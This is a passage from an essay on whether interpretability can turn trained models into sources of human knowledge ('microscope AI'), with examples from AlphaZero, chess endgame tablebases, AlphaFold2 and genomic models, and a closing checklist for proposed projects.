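| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the grandmasters went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But those counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3 when calculated across concepts in the usual way, so the gain is less certain than reported. There was also no comparison group that studied other AlphaZero positions. The researchers acknowledge that the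 grandmasters may partly have learned to look for strange moves, and they call the study a proof of concept.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero moved it further, provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. The sacrifice works because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king, and without that advance White would be losing. This grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

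This is only partly microscope AI. The researchers used the network's activations to group positions, but the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves, which are outputs. Nobody managed to put the concepts into words without oversimplifying them, so a reader could not learn them from a short written statement. Still, the grandmasters applied what they had learned to new positions without AlphaZero's help, which is the most important test of an extracted insight.

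### Endgame tablebases

For positions with few pieces, computers can do much better than AlphaZero without using any concepts. An endgame tablebase is a table of every possible position with a given set of pieces. A program starts from all the checkmates and works backwards, recording which positions lead to a win and how many moves the win takes. Tablebases now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, including kings, so computers can play those positions perfectly.

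People have found this perfect play hard to learn from. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, describe how John Roycroft, whom they considered the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied the ending of two bishops against a knight, for which they had a complete database from computer scientist Ken Thompson. When they tested Roycroft afterwards, he had achieved "at least partial mastery" but could not play the whole ending correctly.

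They then moved on to two bishops against a queen, an endgame with about a hundred million positions. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest winning lines in the database and asked them to divide it into phases of play. Only three replied, and all three asked to keep their comments private.

Michie and Hayes-Michie wanted software that would invent the missing concepts and teach them to people. Michie described an earlier case in which a program turned a complete set of endgame positions into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to the right verdict. The tree was correct and quick to use, but chess experts couldn't understand any part of it.

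People did learn some things from tablebases. In 1983, Thompson's database showed that two bishops generally beat a knight, ignoring the rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. Endgame theory had held that the knight could draw if the defender reached a certain fortress-like position. People can state the new result in a sentence and apply it to new positions. In the 1990s the grandmaster John Nunn wrote three books analysing more than twenty of Thompson's endings, and he expected people to keep finding explanations of them that were easier to follow.

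A program with enough computation to work through every position, like the one that builds a tablebase, never needs the shared features that AlphaZero's network has to use to judge positions. But the contrast between the two is probably less sharp than it looks, because Michie and Hayes-Michie deliberately chose an ending that people found impenetrable, while Schut and colleagues kept only the concepts they could teach to another network.

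### Biological models

Biology is a more useful test of microscope AI because so many of its mechanisms are unknown. AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence, but Boge and Mosig (2025) argue in *Put it to the Test* that it hasn't made the folding process easier to understand, because it doesn't provide a mechanism.

Boge and Mosig use the history of scurvy to explain why this matters. Lemons cured the disease, and in 1797 the British navy began to give sailors a daily ration. The cure then failed unpredictably for more than a century, partly because people boiled the juice or stored it in copper, which damaged an ingredient nobody knew about. The discovery of vitamin C explained the failures and led to a cheap synthetic version. Boge and Mosig conclude that scientists should test explanations drawn from AI models as they would any other.

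Most of the features researchers have found in biological models so far match things biologists already knew. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) extracted more than 107,000 features from Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on gene activity in single cells. Between 29% and 59% of them matched entries in standard biological databases. But the models seemed to have learned mainly which genes are active together, and little about which genes control which. Even with data from several tissues, the test for control succeeded for only 5 of 48 transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off.

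The unmatched features could include discoveries, but someone has to work out what they mean. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses language models to propose labels for features in Boltz-1, an open-source relative of AlphaFold, and turns each label into a prediction that could prove false. Some research groups cannot afford labelling at this scale. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library for models of DNA, includes a tool for relating features to measured biological properties, but the paper describes the tool as an initial step rather than a validated tool for discovery.

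The clearest recent claim of a discovery concerns Alzheimer's disease. In January 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published a study of Pleiades, a model that the company Prima Mente had trained on DNA and its chemical markings. Pleiades can detect signs of Alzheimer's in fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. Goodfire concluded that the lengths of the fragments carry part of the signal, and tested this by training a simple model on fragment lengths alone. Given one random person with the disease and one without, that model would pick out the patient 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

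This is close to what microscope AI is meant to provide, since anyone who can measure fragment lengths can use the finding without Pleiades. The finding is also biologically plausible, because fragment patterns reflect how cells package their DNA and how they die, according to the biotechnology news outlet GEN. But Goodfire ran the supporting test itself, and its check on robustness was a pilot study. Neither is independent confirmation, which would require another group to find the same signal in new patients.

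Researchers can sometimes find out what information a model uses without looking inside it. Boge and Mosig describe how particle physicists statistically removed certain physical quantities from a network's data. The network's performance collapsed, which showed that it had been relying on those quantities. People who have only an oracle can run the same kind of experiment.

### Olah's curve and the other kind of failure

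Even if a model must abstract, people may not understand its abstractions. Olah conjectured that this difficulty rises and falls as models improve. Very simple models, such as a straight line fitted to data, are easy to interpret. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and rely on muddled substitutes. More capable models are clearer again. Olah's example was that InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, is easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until models reach roughly human level, after which their concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien. Hubinger suspects that models would become harder to interpret at that point only because of human limits, and that people with help from AI might keep up.

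Chess offers some support for both halves of the conjecture. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could read many human concepts from the network, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. Schut and colleagues found that activations in a late layer covered 8,269 independent directions for positions from AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for positions from human games, so AlphaZero may use some concepts that human players don't.

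*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a grandmaster-level transformer with 270 million parameters. Early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper representations as alien. However, the study compares layers of one model, while Olah's curve compares models of different ability. A late layer might also lose a human concept because the network has already used it and only needs to choose a move.

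Simulation is a different kind of failure, because people already understand the concepts involved. To follow a network that runs rule 30, a person needs only "left", "centre" and "right", but may still have to run every step to learn the outcome. Better teaching or an AI interpreter might help people grasp an alien concept, as the grandmasters' progress suggests, but wouldn't help when there is no shortcut to the outcome.

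More capable models may simulate more. They can do more sequential computation before answering, so more of them may pass the point at which simulation works better, as it did for rule 54. Models that write and run programs can also simulate outside their own weights. People could at least read those programs, but they might find no more insight in them than in a tablebase.

The opposing argument is that most real systems would take far too much computation to simulate in full. The atmosphere contains about 10⁴⁴ molecules, and nobody could measure their starting positions even if a computer could track them. A more capable weather model would still have to summarise. It might make finer distinctions than today's models, but it would also contain more structure. The paper that introduced epiplexity makes the same prediction about natural data in general. Solving chess exhaustively is also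 well out of reach, since a game starts with 32 pieces and tablebases stop at seven. If this view is right, alien concepts and sheer quantity are bigger threats to microscope AI than simulation is.

The second argument seems stronger for most systems scientists study. Full simulation is most practical for small systems with short, exact rules, such as automata, board games with few pieces, and computer programs. People usually wrote those rules themselves, so they already had less to learn from microscope AI. But a model can also both simulate and abstract, as GraphCast does by running a reduced description of the weather step by step. People might learn a great deal from that description and still have to run the model to get next week's forecast.

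### A checklist for a proposed microscope project

Four questions help to show whether a project is likely to give people knowledge or only an oracle:

1. **Does anyone already know the system's rule?** If not, recovering it would be a discovery even if the model simulates, as with the forces in dusty plasma. If so, the project has to find something beyond the rule, such as a shortcut or a large-scale regularity.
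2. **Do people want exact or approximate predictions?** If they need the exact state of a system that has no known shortcut, they should expect to keep running the model. If they need only one aspect of it, or a rough answer, a regularity may be enough.
3. **Does the model have enough computation to simulate?** Researchers can compare the number of sequential steps in the model with the number in the system, counting any text or programs that the model writes along the way. If the model has far fewer and still predicts well in unfamiliar conditions, it has probably found some structure worth looking for.
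4. **Does an extracted claim help people predict new cases without the model?** Researchers could give the claim to one randomly chosen group and have a second group spend the same time studying examples of the model's predictions. Both groups would then predict new cases with the model switched off. A feature that only matches a familiar label hasn't passed this test.

AlphaFold2 does well on the first three questions. Physicists know the forces between atoms, but biologists mostly want a protein's final shape, to within a small error, and would value any general principle that predicts it. A protein usually takes a microsecond or longer to fold, and a standard simulation advances about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) per step, so simulating the folding usually takes at least a billion steps. AlphaFold2 has far fewer layers than that, so it must be abstracting. To answer the fourth question,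 someone would have to extract a principle from AlphaFold2 and show that biologists who know the principle predict the shapes of new proteins better than biologists who have only studied the model's predictions.
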